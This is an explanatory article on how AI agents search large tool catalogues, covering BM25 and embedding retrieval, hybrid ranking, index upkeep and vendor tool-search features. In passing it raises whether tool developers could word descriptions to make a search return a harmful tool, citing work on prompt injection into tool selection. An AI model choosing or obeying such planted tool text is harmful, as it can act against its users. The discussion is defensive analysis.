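# How AI agents find tools in large catalogues: semantic search, its failures and their safety implications

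## Why agents search for their tools

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out tasks as well as write replies. The model produces only text, so to send an email or query a database, the agent relies on tools, which are functions that ordinary software runs at the model's request. If an agent has ten tools, that software can include all ten in the model's input every time. Some agents now have hundreds or thousands of tools, and their developers often add a search that goes through all the tool descriptions and gives the model only the few that seem to fit the task.

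### One request, from question to call

The worked example in Anthropic's *Tool search tool*, a documentation page for developers who build on the company's Claude models, starts with a user asking about the weather in San Francisco. The model has no weather data, but it has a tool definition, the text that describes a tool to the model. This definition contains a name (get_weather), a one-line description and two arguments, a required location and an optional unit of temperature. The model reads the definition together with the question and outputs a structured request to call get_weather with "San Francisco" and "fahrenheit" filled in. The surrounding software runs the function and passes the result back to the model, which can then answer the user. The wording of the definition matters a good deal because it is the model's only source of information about this particular tool.

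In that example, the developer wrote the definition into the program. Many definitions now come through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that programs called MCP servers use to offer tools to agents. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) uses the official documentation's term "host" for the AI application that connects to these servers. The host keeps a separate client, a small connecting component, for each server.

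*Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps that follow. On connecting, the host requests the definitions of each server's tools. When the user sends a message, the host combines it with those definitions in one prompt. The model picks a tool and writes the arguments, and the host sends the call to the server, which executes it. The loop repeats until the model judges the request satisfied. According to *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications*, the standard does not specify a point at which a person must approve a call before it runs, so the host's developer decides whether to ask for approval.

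Li and colleagues calculate that connecting M applications to N tools one pair at a time takes on the order of M × N adapters, while a shared standard takes M + N. For ten applications and 200 tools, that is 210 adapters instead of about 2,000. This saving also makes it easy to connect an agent to far more tools than any one task needs.

A search's catalogue is the set of tools it can return. MCP does not specify how much of the catalogue the model has to see. *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026) reports that existing implementations put the full definitions into the prompt.

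### What it costs to show everything

A model's context window is the maximum amount of text it can take in at once, measured in tokens (short words or pieces of words). Tool definitions share this window with the user's messages, the results of earlier calls and the model's own reasoning. The agent also resends the definitions with every request, because a language model retains nothing between requests. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) makes this point about MCP catalogues specifically.

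According to Anthropic's documentation, tool definitions for a typical setup of five services take up about 55,000 tokens before the model does any work. *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform*, the launch post for Anthropic's search feature, lists 58 tools in that setup, including 35 from GitHub that take about 26,000 tokens and 11 from Slack that take about 21,000. Within Anthropic, tool definitions had reached 134,000 tokens before anyone trimmed them. These figures are Anthropic's own, from pages that present its product as a solution to the problem.

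Other measurements are similar. Li and colleagues, most of them at Alibaba Cloud, gave several models 60 tools for managing virtual networks and a task that took about ten rounds of tool selection. Each round used some 27,000 tokens with GPT-5.2 and 93,000 with Claude Opus 4.5. The whole task cost an estimated $0.09 and $1.00 respectively, even with the repeated text cached from the second round on. Context windows of a million tokens filled up at roughly 600 to 800 tools. Waiting time also grew, and with 120 tools Qwen3-MAX took more than 100 seconds to get from prompt to finished call. The study is independent of Anthropic but not disinterested, since Alibaba Cloud has its own remedy, a gateway with built-in search. The number of tokens per tool varies a great deal with how wordy the definitions are. Anthropic's 58 tools average about 950 tokens each, whereas Repantis, Gawde and colleagues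 (2026), in *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?*, put the figure at roughly 200 per description.

Giving an agent many tools also makes it less accurate, though the evidence for this is less clear. Anthropic says Claude gets worse at picking the right tool when more than 30 to 50 are available, but gives no experiment for that threshold. The launch post reports that search raised accuracy in internal tests on large tool libraries, from 49% to 74% for Claude Opus 4 and from 79.5% to 88.1% for Opus 4.5, but it doesn't describe the tasks.

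*Scaling Enterprise Agent Routing* (Gillespie and Perry, 2026) is the most informative outside test. It varied how much models saw of the catalogue of a workplace assistant already in use, which has 584 tools grouped into 110 specialised agents. It scored them by F1, which combines the share of a model's choices that were right with the share of the right tools that it chose. When a request named its tool ("send a Gmail"), models scored above 90% at every catalogue size. When a request only described the need ("email the team about Monday's deadline"), GPT-5.4 fell from 58.2% with 51 tools to 42.1% with all 584, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 66.3% to 45.9%. On real users' requests, GPT-5.4 scored even lower, at 27.9% with the full catalogue.

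None of this confirms a threshold at 30 to 50 tools. The smallest catalogue in that test already had 51, and the curve bent at 40 to 60 agents, or more than 200 tools at about five per agent. *HumanMCP* (2026) covers the lower range, but only with small, older models such as GPT-4o-mini. Their accuracy fell from about 98% with 10 tools to 92% with 50 and 88% with 100, which looks more like a gradual decline than a sudden drop. On a public benchmark, Li and colleagues saw Qwen3.6-plus drop from 92.4% with 15 tools to 78.2% with 640.

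Other tests found much less harm. *GatewayBench* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) added up to 1,500 unrelated tools to the prompts of agents running on GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4. Token use grew in proportion, but task success fell only slightly. In *ComplexMCP* (2026), GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 did markedly worse once there were more than 300 candidate tools, while Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4 largely maintained their performance.

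Much of the disagreement probably arises from differences in how similar the tools are. Zheng and colleagues removed any added tool whose subject overlapped with the task, because their stand-in tools only returned errors and a sensible call to one would have counted as a failure. Their experiment therefore measures the effect of adding unrelated tools. The workplace catalogue contains two email services, two project trackers and several writing aids, so more than one tool could often fit a vague request. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) likewise identifies confusability as the main cause of declining accuracy.

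*DynamicMCPBench* (2026) fits this explanation poorly. It filled the offered pool with look-alikes that had the same names as the real tools but were on other servers, and the accuracy of five models stayed flat. Most failures in that test involved long chains of calls, which may have hidden smaller effects. Loading every definition always uses extra tokens, but any loss of accuracy depends on the model, how much the tools overlap and how vaguely users ask.

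### Retrieval and selection

When an agent searches for tools, choosing one takes two steps. A search first returns a short list from the catalogue (retrieval), and the model then picks a tool from those it can see (selection). Repantis and colleagues argue that anyone diagnosing a failure should check separately whether the right tool was on the list, whether the model chose it, and whether the call then worked.

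Retrieval can fail even when the model's judgment is sound. For example, the user in San Francisco might ask whether to pack an umbrella, and the software might search the catalogue for the word "umbrella". A search by shared words would return nothing, because the definition of get_weather does not contain that word. The model would very likely have picked the tool if it had seen the definition.

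*TRACER* (Kher, DK and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite failure in its experiments. A customer asked for a prepaid return label. The model could see the entire catalogue, including a tool called get_return_label, but it tried to start a return by calling return_delivered_order_items. A search could not have added anything, because the right tool was already visible. Similar errors were common on 315 steps that required one of five narrow order-handling tools, where GPT-5.4 chose a broad one, get_order_details, 36.4% of the time.

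Gillespie and Perry measured the effects of both retrieval and selection on their 584 tools. GPT-5.4 scored 42.1% when it saw every tool and 52.5% when semantic search cut the list to 20. The score rose to 68.8% when the list of 20 always included every right answer, with random tools filling the remaining places. Imperfect retrieval therefore lowered the score by about 16 points. Most of the remaining shortfall from 100% comes from selection, though part of it reflects the scoring. With the full catalogue, a request had 3.2 acceptable tools on average, and a model that named only one of them lost marks.

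A longer list of search results is more likely to contain the right tool, but it also makes that tool harder to pick out. Repantis and colleagues trained a small program to decide how long the list should be for each request, and compared it with a fixed list of five. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose correctly 93.1% of the time from the adaptive lists, which were shorter, and 87.1% of the time from the fixed ones. On a benchmark of 3,251 tools, the right tool ranked between 6th and 20th for 76 of the 600 test requests, so a list of five could never include it. The program searched a little deeper on these requests and found the right tool in 16.7% of them.

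Search can also make agents less accurate. Kher and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 on a catalogue of 21 tools and found that it picked the right one 82.4% of the time from the full list, but 72.7% when a search by description cut the list to five. The test had only 131 steps, so the exact gap means little. Their own method ranks tools by which ones earlier successful runs used at the same point. On a catalogue of 128 tools, it scored 61.9% while showing five at a time, compared with 57.2% for the full list. On a banking catalogue, it did worse than the full list with both GPT-5.4 and Grok-4, because a few general-purpose tools accounted for a large share of the calls and the preceding steps didn't predict when the agent would need them. Anthropic advises developers with fewer than ten tools not to use search.

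### From research problem to product feature

Researchers worked on large tool collections before many products had them. In 2023, Toolformer trained a language model to insert tool calls into its own text. ToolLLM, first released the same year, covered more than 16,000 real web interfaces. According to *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, it also introduced a neural network to search them. Gorilla trained a model to choose among interfaces using search results in its prompt.

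Most tests of tool-using agents skipped the search. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Retrieval Models Aren't Tool-Savvy* that the usual benchmark gave the model 10 to 20 relevant tools that its makers had picked by hand, while the marketplace RapidAPI alone listed more than 52,000. When they replaced one benchmark's hand-picked tools with actual search results, the agents' performance dropped substantially.

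MCP made this problem common. Anthropic released the standard in 2024, and *MCP vs CLI for AI Agents* (2026) dates its adoption by Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud division to 2025. Li and colleagues counted on the order of 10,000 MCP servers within 13 months. Many were in public registries, from which anyone can install them. Products at first coped by limiting the number of tools in use. The coding agents Cursor and Cline set the limit at 40, according to *Network and Systems Performance Characterization of MCP-Enabled LLM Agents* (2025).

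In November 2025 Anthropic added tool search to the interface developers use to access its models. Developers could submit a whole catalogue and mark most of the tools to load only when a search returned them. OpenAI has since introduced its own tool search, which works on named groups of tools. Companies also run searches in gateways, which are shared programs that sit between their agents and many MCP servers.

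Using a search to choose which tools are shown to the model raises questions that showing it a complete list does not. Does the search find the right tool? Can someone make it return a harmful one, given that tool developers write the text it searches? And which tools can the agent still use, if a tool that isn't shown to the model would still run when called?

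## How tool descriptions are indexed and matched to a request

Before anyone makes a request, software collects the tool definitions, chooses which parts to make searchable and stores those parts in an index, a data structure that allows fast lookup. When a request comes in, the software compares it with the entries, ranks them and gives the model the top few. Before this last step, some systems reorder a shortlist using a slower, more careful comparison.

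### From definitions to an index

*Hybrid Semantic Tool Discovery for Enterprise MCP Gateway* (Saha, Wang and Manoharan, 2026) describes SCOUT, the search PayPal runs over more than 2,000 internal tools. The gateway fetches tool definitions from each MCP server and keeps copies so that it can build the index even when a server is temporarily unreachable. It then uses a fixed template to write a short document for each tool. The document gives the tool's name, the name and description of its server, the tool's own description, and each argument with its type, its permitted values and whether the tool requires it.

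The fields included in the index determine what a request can match. The get_weather tool in Anthropic's example has an optional argument for the temperature unit, so a request that mentions Fahrenheit can match that argument if the index includes arguments. PayPal's engineers added the server descriptions to help with requests that mention an area of work but no particular tool. They also put the server's name in front of each tool's name, because two servers can both offer a tool called "search". The tools' developers write nearly all of this text, and they can word it to suit the search as well as to inform the model.

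### Matching words with BM25

The older way to compare a request with these documents is to look for shared words. BM25, a formula that grew out of work on document search at London's City University in the 1980s and 1990s, does this with two corrections. It gives rare words more weight, and it stops long documents from winning merely because they contain more words. For a request q and a tool document d, the score is

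BM25(d, q) = Σ IDF(t) × f(t, d) × (k₁ + 1) / [ f(t, d) + k₁ × (1 − b + b × |d| / avgdl) ]

where the sum runs over the words t in the request.

- f(t, d) is the number of times the word occurs in the document. A word that doesn't occur there adds nothing.
- k₁ controls how quickly repetition stops helping. Its usual value is between 1.2 and 2, and however often a word occurs, the fraction never reaches k₁ + 1.
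- |d| is the document's length in words and avgdl is the average length in the index. The constant b, usually 0.75, sets how strongly the formula marks down longer documents.
- IDF(t), the inverse document frequency, is the weight for rarity. A common version is ln[1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5)], where N is the number of documents and n the number that contain the word. In a catalogue of 2,000 tools, a word found in 20 documents has a weight of 4.58 and a word found in 500 has a weight of 1.39.

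Suppose a user writes "tell Maria the meeting moved to 3pm", and the catalogue has three tools with these invented descriptions: send_message ("Send a text message to a contact"), update_event ("Change the time or place of a meeting in the calendar") and delete_event ("Remove a meeting from the calendar"). The user wants to send a message, but once the search has dropped words such as "the" and "to", the only word the request shares with any description is "meeting". With k₁ at 1.2 and b at 0.75, delete_event scores 0.52, update_event 0.43 and send_message zero. The deletion tool ranks first only because its description is shorter than that of update_event, which also contains "meeting".

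BM25 does better when people use the catalogue's own vocabulary. It will usually find a tool or cloud resource if the request contains its exact name, because such names are rare and BM25 gives rare terms a lot of weight.

### Matching meaning with embeddings

The alternative is to compare embeddings. An embedding model is a neural network trained to turn texts into lists of numbers, called vectors, so that texts with similar meanings have vectors that are close together. The vector for "Tell Maria" can therefore be close to the one for "send a text message", even though the two phrases share no words.

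*Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual arrangement, a dual encoder. One encoder turns the request into a vector, and another does the same for each tool document. A similarity function compares the vectors, and the search returns the k tools with the highest similarity. Both encoders can be the same model, as they are at PayPal, where every request and every document becomes a list of 3,072 numbers. Because neither encoder needs the other's text, the software can compute all the tool vectors in advance and encode only the request when it arrives.

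The most common measure is cosine similarity:

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ × ‖d‖)

The software multiplies the two vectors number by number, adds up the products and divides by the vectors' lengths. The result is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

This example uses invented three-number vectors for the Maria request and three tools to keep the arithmetic short. Each vector has length 1, so calculating similarity requires no division. The request is (0.6, 0.8, 0) and send_message is (0.8, 0.6, 0), so their similarity is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96. The similarity is 0.80 for update_event, at (0, 1, 0), and 0.768 for delete_event, at (0, 0.96, 0.28). The right tool, send_message, ranks first in this case.

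But the other two are almost tied, even though one edits an event and the other deletes it. Both descriptions concern calendar meetings, and that shared subject dominates their vectors. The score doesn't reflect how much harder a deletion is to undo. Real catalogues have the same difficulty. When Saha and colleagues searched PayPal's catalogue for "schedule a calendar meeting", the top result was respond_to_meeting, a tool for answering someone else's invitation. A suitable tool appeared lower in the top five.

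Mudunuri, Wan and colleagues (March 2026) tested search by embeddings alone in *Semantic Tool Discovery for Large Language Models*. They indexed 121 tools from five MCP servers, covering files, a database, Slack, GitHub, and time and weather, and ran 140 requests against the index. For 97.1% of requests, at least one relevant tool was among the first three results. This figure, which appears in the paper's abstract, is lenient because the requests had an average of about three relevant tools each. The first three results contained only 59.6% of all the relevant tools, and the first ten contained 90.6%.

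Search performed worst on file tools, leaving half of the relevant ones out of the top three results. Mudunuri and colleagues attribute this to the similarity of tools such as read_file, write_file, copy_file and move_file. They also found that a request like "Help me with my project" returned tools from several servers, since it could refer to almost any of them.

The paper's numbers should be read with some caution. It reports a precision of 92.1% and a hit rate of 85.0% for searches that return one tool, but these should be equal, since both then measure the share of requests for which that tool was relevant. It also reports the same 99.6% saving in tokens whether the model receives one tool or ten out of 121, which is hardly possible. The general pattern, that finding one useful tool is much easier than finding all of them, doesn't depend on these details.

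Comparing a request with every vector is slow in a very large catalogue, so many systems use an approximate search that examines only promising regions of the index. In Li and colleagues' tests at Alibaba Cloud, such a search took about 200 to 240 milliseconds, and the time hardly changed as the catalogue grew from hundreds of tools to around 10,000.

### Combining the two rankings

Word matching handles exact names well, and embeddings handle paraphrases, so many systems run both and merge the results, which engineers call hybrid search. Adding the two scores makes little sense because cosine similarity normally stays below 1 while BM25 has no fixed upper limit. *Conversational Query Engine for Mixed-Modality Heterogeneous Enterprise Data Sources* (2026), which describes a search over company documents, gives this mismatch as the reason for merging ranks instead of scores.

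The usual method for merging ranked lists is Reciprocal Rank Fusion (RRF). Each tool gets a score of 1 / (60 + rank) from every list on which it appears, and the search adds up these scores. The constant 60 is conventional and keeps the top few places from counting too much. PayPal uses RRF and takes three times as many candidates from each list as it intends to return, so it merges two lists of 15 to produce a final list of five.

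Applied to the Maria request, RRF produces an awkward result.

| Tool | Cosine similarity (rank) | BM25 score (rank) | RRF score |
|---|---|---|---|
| send_message | 0.96 (1) | 0 (not listed) | 0.01639 |
| update_event | 0.80 (2) | 0.43 (2) | 0.03226 |
| delete_event | 0.768 (3) | 0.52 (1) | 0.03227 |

The right tool drops from first place to last, and the deletion tool comes first by a very small margin. This happens because, with lists of 15 and a constant of 60, any tool that both methods find outranks any tool that only one finds, however high that method ranks it. The lowest score for a tool on both lists is 2/75, or about 0.027, while the highest score for a tool on one list is 1/61, or about 0.016. In a large catalogue the two lists may overlap very little, which leaves room for tools from a single list. But if the obvious word in a request matches the wrong group of tools, the right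 tool can still be left out.

Hybrid search has nevertheless done well in practice. Li and colleagues tested it on 3,616 Alibaba Cloud tools, and it placed the right tool among the first 15 results 98.2% of the time, compared with 83.1% for embeddings alone and 67.7% for BM25 alone. Cloud tools are full of product names and resource identifiers, which embeddings tend to fail to distinguish. On 640 tools from ToolBench, a public benchmark with more generic descriptions, hybrid search scored only slightly higher than embeddings alone, 97.5% to 95.5%.

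Saha and colleagues report that PayPal's hybrid search put a suitable tool in the top five for 43 of 45 test requests, counting some partial matches as successes. One of the successes was "send a Slack message to a channel". PayPal uses Microsoft Teams and has no Slack tools, and the search correctly returned teams_send_message. They say BM25 alone found nothing because no description contains "Slack". That explanation is odd, since BM25 scores any description that shares a word with the request, and the request also contains "send", "message" and "channel".

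In another test, hybrid search did worse than embeddings alone. Lumer, Gulati and colleagues (2025), at the consultancy PwC, built 5,000 financial tools for *ScaleMCP*, five for each of a thousand large American companies. They measured recall at 5, the share of the needed tools that appear in the first five results. With one of OpenAI's embedding models, search by embeddings reached 0.83, BM25 reached 0.57 and hybrid search reached 0.72. A merged list scores between its two sources when the weaker method adds few correct tools of its own and pushes others down. Developers therefore have reason to test both methods on their own catalogue before merging them.

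### Reranking a shortlist

A dual encoder is fast because it encodes the request and the tool separately, but it never processes the two together. *BIM Information Extraction Through LLM-based Adaptive Exploration* (2026) searches technical documentation with a cross-encoder, which it describes as a model that reads the request and a candidate together and produces a relevance score for the pair. A cross-encoder has to run again for every pair, so developers apply it only to a shortlist from the first search. A general language model can also score the shortlist, but it needs more computation. For the Maria request, either model would have a fair chance of matching "tell" to send_message, provided that send_message was on the shortlist.

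In the ScaleMCP tests, reranking improved the order of the results more than their contents. With the best version of the index, plain embedding search had a recall at 5 of 0.912. Recall stayed at 0.912 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the reranker and fell to 0.896 with a commercial cross-encoder from Cohere. NDCG, which is higher when relevant tools are nearer the top, rose from 0.634 to 0.672 with Claude and to 0.642 with Cohere.

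The cross-encoder had mixed effects on agents' performance, although Lumer and colleagues write that it consistently improved this too. They scored ten models on how often each called the correct tools in the correct way. Adding the cross-encoder to embedding search raised the score of OpenAI's o3 from 22.2% to 36.1%, barely changed the scores of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, and lowered that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 28.5% to 23.1%.

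### Indexing more than the description

A tool's description explains what the tool does, often in its developer's language, while users talk about what they need. To narrow this gap, developers can store questions a user might ask alongside the description, or have a language model enrich the description itself. ScaleMCP took the first approach and had a language model write up to ten questions for each type of tool, with a company's name, stock symbol or other alias filled in. With ten questions per tool, recall at 5 rose from 0.83 to 0.91 for one OpenAI embedding model, from 0.82 to 0.85 for another, and from 0.57 to 0.66 for BM25.

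These gains are probably somewhat overstated. Lumer and colleagues note that they used similar prompts to generate the stored questions and the test questions, which may have made the two unusually alike. Testing with questions from real users would give a better estimate of the benefit.

Adding extra text also means deciding how much each part should count. The simple approach is to join the name, description, arguments and questions into one text and embed that. ScaleMCP tried a weighted average instead. It embedded each part separately, multiplied each vector by a chosen weight, added the vectors and scaled the result to length 1. One version gave the name, description and arguments 20% of the weight each and the questions 40%. Another left out the arguments and gave the questions 50%.

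Neither version beat the joined text in plain embedding search, with recall at 5 of 0.886 and 0.891 against 0.912. Lumer and colleagues think weighting may do better with human-written requests, because their tools and questions shared so many company names and financial terms. They have not yet shown this, and for now the evidence for adding questions is much stronger than the evidence for weighting.

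The index can also include the servers or specialised agents that tools belong to. Some systems search first for a server and then for a tool on that server. This saves work, but a server's short description may not mention the tool the user needs. If send_message belongs to a server described as "office productivity suite", a search of server descriptions for the Maria request could easily miss that server.

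Lumer, Nizar and colleagues (2025) propose a remedy in *Tool-to-Agent Retrieval*. They put tools and their parent agents (which can be MCP servers) in the same index and record which agent each tool belongs to. A search ranks tools and agents together. The software then goes down the ranking, replacing each tool with its parent agent and skipping agents already listed, until it has enough agents. An agent can therefore be listed because its own description matches the request or because one of its tools does.

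They tested this on LiveMCPBench, a set of 95 realistic questions with 70 servers and 527 tools. The right servers were in the top five 83% of the time, compared with 74% for ScaleMCP and 70% for MCP-Zero, an earlier method that picks the server first. The improvement over MCP-Zero held for all eight embedding models they tried. But the test only scored whether the search found the right server, and an agent still has to pick the right tool from it. The searches also went through each question step by step, using steps supplied by the benchmark. An agent that has to work out the steps itself may do less well.

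### Generating an identifier instead of searching

A different approach trains the language model to name the right tool itself, without an index. The simplest version adds one token to the model's vocabulary for each tool, and the model calls a tool by producing its token. ToolBench has nearly 47,000 tools, so a model such as Llama 3 would need that many new tokens on top of its original vocabulary of about 128,000.

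In *ToolWeaver*, Fang, Ye and colleagues (2026) represent each tool by a short sequence of codes, each narrowing the choice further. Two sets of 1,000 codes could label a million tools with only 2,000 new tokens. The codes are based on an embedding of the tool's documentation and on records of which tools appear in the same tasks, so a weather tool and an air-quality tool can share their first code. Fang and colleagues then train the model in two stages, first to produce the right codes for a request and then to carry out whole tasks. While the model picks a tool, the software blocks any sequence that doesn't match a real tool.

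The ToolWeaver paper tested its method on ToolBench with the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. The main measure was NDCG for the top result alone, on a scale of 0 to 100. On requests that needed a single tool, ToolWeaver scored 91.2. ToolGen, which uses one token per tool, scored 88.5, a search model trained on ToolBench scored 75.9, ordinary embeddings 50.5 and BM25 26.9. On requests that combined tools from different categories, ToolWeaver scored 88 and the trained search model 28. This last comparison may overstate ToolWeaver's advantage, because an earlier paper reported 52 for the same search model.

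In the same group of difficult requests, ToolWeaver completed 52.2% of the solvable tasks and ToolGen completed 36.3%. On tasks that used several tools from one category, ToolGen was slightly ahead, with 45.1% to ToolWeaver's 44.0%.

The training also raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts ordinary text, from 6.3 to 25.4 with ToolWeaver and to 104.5 with ToolGen. The quality of ToolWeaver's summaries barely changed, so perplexity may overstate the practical damage.

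Changes to the catalogue are a bigger obstacle. Each new tool needs a code, and the model has to learn what that code stands for, whereas a search index needs only one more entry. Mudunuri and colleagues could embed and index a new tool in under two seconds. But a search model can also do worse on tools it wasn't trained on. ToolLLM's search model was nearly perfect on ToolBench, which it was trained on. When Li and colleagues tested it on 3,616 Alibaba Cloud tools, it found the right one in the top 15 only 78.6% of the time, less often than an ordinary embedding model. They consider it impractical to retrain the model after every change in a live service.

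### Keeping the index up to date

An index is a copy of the tool descriptions, so it can go out of date when developers add tools, rename arguments, rewrite descriptions or shut servers down. A search can't find a tool that is missing from the index, even if the tool's server is running and would respond to a call.

ScaleMCP keeps its index current with hashes, short fingerprints that change whenever the underlying text changes. The software fetches the current list of tools and computes a hash from each one's name, description and arguments. If the hash is already in the index, the software leaves that entry alone. Otherwise the tool is new or its definition has changed, so the software marks it for indexing. It then deletes every entry whose hash no longer matches a current tool, and finally creates entries for the marked tools. Unchanged tools don't need to be re-embedded, which matters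 in a catalogue of thousands.

The hash covers only the tool's definition, so if a developer changes what the tool does but not that text, the hash stays the same and the index isn't updated. When the text does change, this procedure indexes the new version automatically, without requiring a person to read it.

PayPal's system also tracks whether servers are working. A server's tools enter the index when an administrator approves the server. The gateway removes them after repeated connection failures and restores them once the server responds to a test. A scheduled job finds recently changed servers, fetches their definitions again and rebuilds their entries. It writes the new entries before deleting the old ones, so tools stay searchable during an update.

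The search method can change even when the index is current. If the outside service that computes PayPal's embeddings fails, the gateway falls back on BM25 alone. The search for the Maria request would then return two calendar tools and no tool for sending a message, although the same request might have worked an hour earlier.

The effect of an out-of-date entry depends on what has changed. If the tool no longer exists, the search can still return it, taking up one of perhaps five places in the results and leading to a call that fails. If a developer has given the tool a new purpose, the search will keep matching it to requests for the old one. The most troublesome case is a call that still works but now does something different. Suppose delete_event used to move an event to a recoverable bin and now erases it permanently. A model that reads last week's definition will choose the tool as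 if the event could still be recovered.

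## Who runs the search, and when tools enter the model's context

Either the application or the model can run the search. In application-run search, the software around the model takes the user's request, looks for matching tools and adds the best matches to the prompt before the model reads it. In model-run search, the model starts with a search tool, decides whether it needs anything from the catalogue and writes the query itself. It can read the results and search again. Both designs can use the same index and ranking method, but they fail on different requests.

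### Searching before the model runs

LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests to many companies' models, offers optional application-run search. According to its documentation page *MCP Semantic Tool Filter*, the gateway indexes the descriptions of all connected tools when it starts up, then compares each incoming request with them. By default, it ignores tools with a similarity below 0.3 and passes on at most ten of the rest, but developers can change both limits. LiteLLM says the comparison typically takes less than 50 milliseconds, and the model doesn't have to use a turn to search.

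The model doesn't have to initiate a search either. If a user in San Francisco asks whether to pack an umbrella, the filter may add get_weather to the prompt, so the model has a forecast tool in its context.

This approach is weak because the search uses only the user's words, and the model cannot get another list if the right tool is missing. LiteLLM passes every tool to the model when the filter fails, which should cover an outage at the embedding service. This presumably doesn't help when the search runs normally but ranks the right tool too low to make the list.

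A single search also tends to miss tools that become necessary halfway through a task. Suppose send_message needs Maria's contact number, which only a tool called find_contact can supply. The request "tell Maria the meeting moved to 3pm" doesn't mention looking anyone up, and the need becomes clear only when the model reads the arguments of send_message. In *Tool Recommendation for Multi-Step Agents*, Partee, Stevens and colleagues (2026) report that 504 of the 1,181 tools in the toolkits of their own company, Arcade, need an identifier that only an earlier call can produce.

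The application can reduce this problem by searching again before every step. *TRAJECT-Bench* (2025) compared that approach with a single search based on the user's request and concluded that the results of earlier calls are a better basis for finding and using tools.

However, changing the tool list at every step can raise costs. Model providers cache the processed beginning of a request, and Partee and colleagues put the price of cached text at about a tenth of the normal rate. *CacheRouter* (2026) points out that changing the list between rounds may prevent the provider from reusing that text, so a shorter list doesn't necessarily save money. Its system keeps the main model's tool list fixed and handles all other tools through a separate channel.

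*Explore Separately, Adopt Selectively* (2026) combines the two designs. Its system first searches a pool of 1,897 tools using the text of the task, and the agent can later search again by describing a capability it lacks. If the agent repeats a query, the software leaves out the tools the agent already has and returns the next best ones. When a call fails because an input is missing, the agent can search for a tool that supplies it, as the Maria task would require.

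### One call through Anthropic's tool search

Anthropic illustrates model-run search with the San Francisco weather question. The developer has two tools, get_weather and search_files, and has marked both for deferred loading, which keeps a tool's definition out of the model's context until a search returns it. The developer's software still sends both full definitions to Anthropic's servers with every request, because the servers need the text to search it. But Claude starts with only the user's question and the search tool.

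Claude then writes a query. Anthropic offers two built-in variants of the search, and the developer chooses between them. One takes a regular expression (regex), a pattern of characters to look for, and the other takes ordinary words and ranks the tools with BM25. In the example, Claude uses the regex variant with the pattern "weather". The servers compare the pattern with the names and descriptions of each tool and its arguments. They return references to at most five tools by default. Claude can set a different limit and here asks for up to ten, but only get_weather matches.

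The servers replace the reference with the tool's full definition at that point in the conversation. Claude reads the definition and calls the tool as usual. It can call get_weather again in the same conversation without another search.

Deferred loading thus saves space in the context window but doesn't reduce what the developer sends. It governs what the model can read, not what the system would execute. The definitions a search finds go after the existing text, so the cached beginning of the request remains usable. Anthropic also says it searches the definitions in memory and stores nothing afterwards, so there is no index on its servers to go out of date. The developer's own copy of the definitions could still become outdated.

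Neither built-in variant uses embeddings, so a developer who wants search by meaning has to build a custom search tool. That tool must return references in the same format, and the request must still include the definition of every tool it can return. The built-in search accepts up to 10,000 deferred tools.

Matching words is less limiting when the model writes the query. The model can search for "weather" after reading the umbrella question, or "message" after reading the request about Maria. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a test of agents that work with images, gave models a simple keyword search over 511 tools. The three strongest models found 87 to 88% of the tools in a reference solution and called 81 to 83% of them, while a weaker one found 70%. These figures may understate how well the models did, because many tasks can have more than one valid solution.

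The model can still write a query that is too broad. Anthropic recommends giving related tools the same name prefix, such as github_, so that one search matches the whole group. In Anthropic's five-service example, that search would match all 35 GitHub tools but return only five by default, so Claude would need a narrower pattern or a higher limit. A query that matches nothing returns an empty list with no error message, and any retry with other words is up to the model.

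### OpenAI's groups of tools

OpenAI introduced its tool search with GPT-5.4 in March 2026. It differs from Anthropic's mainly in how much information the model has before it searches. Developers can group functions into namespaces, such as "crm" for customer records. The model gets each namespace's name and description from the start, but no details of the deferred functions in it.

OpenAI's developer documentation, *Tool search*, gives an example in which a user asks for a customer's open orders. The model's search call names the `crm` namespace, OpenAI's servers load the deferred function `list_open_orders` from it, and the model calls that function. The model picks a group from a list it can see, whereas Claude has to guess which words a hidden definition contains. OpenAI recommends fewer than ten functions in each namespace, which limits how much text enters the context when the model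 opens one.

Developers can also defer a function that doesn't belong to a namespace. Its name and description then stay in the model's context, and only the specification of its arguments is deferred. This saves fewer tokens, but the function is always visible to the model.

Alternatively, the developer's application can run the search. The model describes the tool it needs, such as one for estimating when an order will arrive, and stops. The application then searches by any method the developer chooses and returns the tool definitions. OpenAI suggests this for catalogues that vary by project or customer. The application can return tools that were not in the original request, so it can add new ones in the middle of a conversation. OpenAI advises developers to check such definitions carefully and to expose only trusted ones.

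### Deferred loading in coding agents

Coding agents have also adopted deferred loading, with some variations. In *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) read the source code of eleven coding agents in the versions current in July 2026, relying on a circulated copy for Anthropic's Claude Code. In the study's April edition, they had described deferred loading as exclusive to Claude Code, but by July they found it in several other agents.

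| Agent | What it withholds at first | How the model gets access |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | All but a core set of its tools | Keyword search, or a request for a tool by its exact name |
| Codex (OpenAI) | Tools from MCP servers, by default | BM25 search |
| Hermes (Nous Research) | Tools from MCP servers and plugins, if their definitions would fill more than 10% of the context window | Three tools that search with BM25, describe a tool and call it |
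| OpenCode | The full text of skills (written instructions for particular tasks) and, in an experimental mode, MCP tools | A tool that fetches a skill, or scripts that the model writes to use the MCP catalogue |
| Mistral Vibe | Nothing | It can delay connecting to MCP servers, but the model sees every tool once they connect |

The tool searches in Claude Code, Codex and Hermes all match words. With standard settings, developers using these agents get something closer to BM25 than to semantic search, which may be the better-known approach in research.

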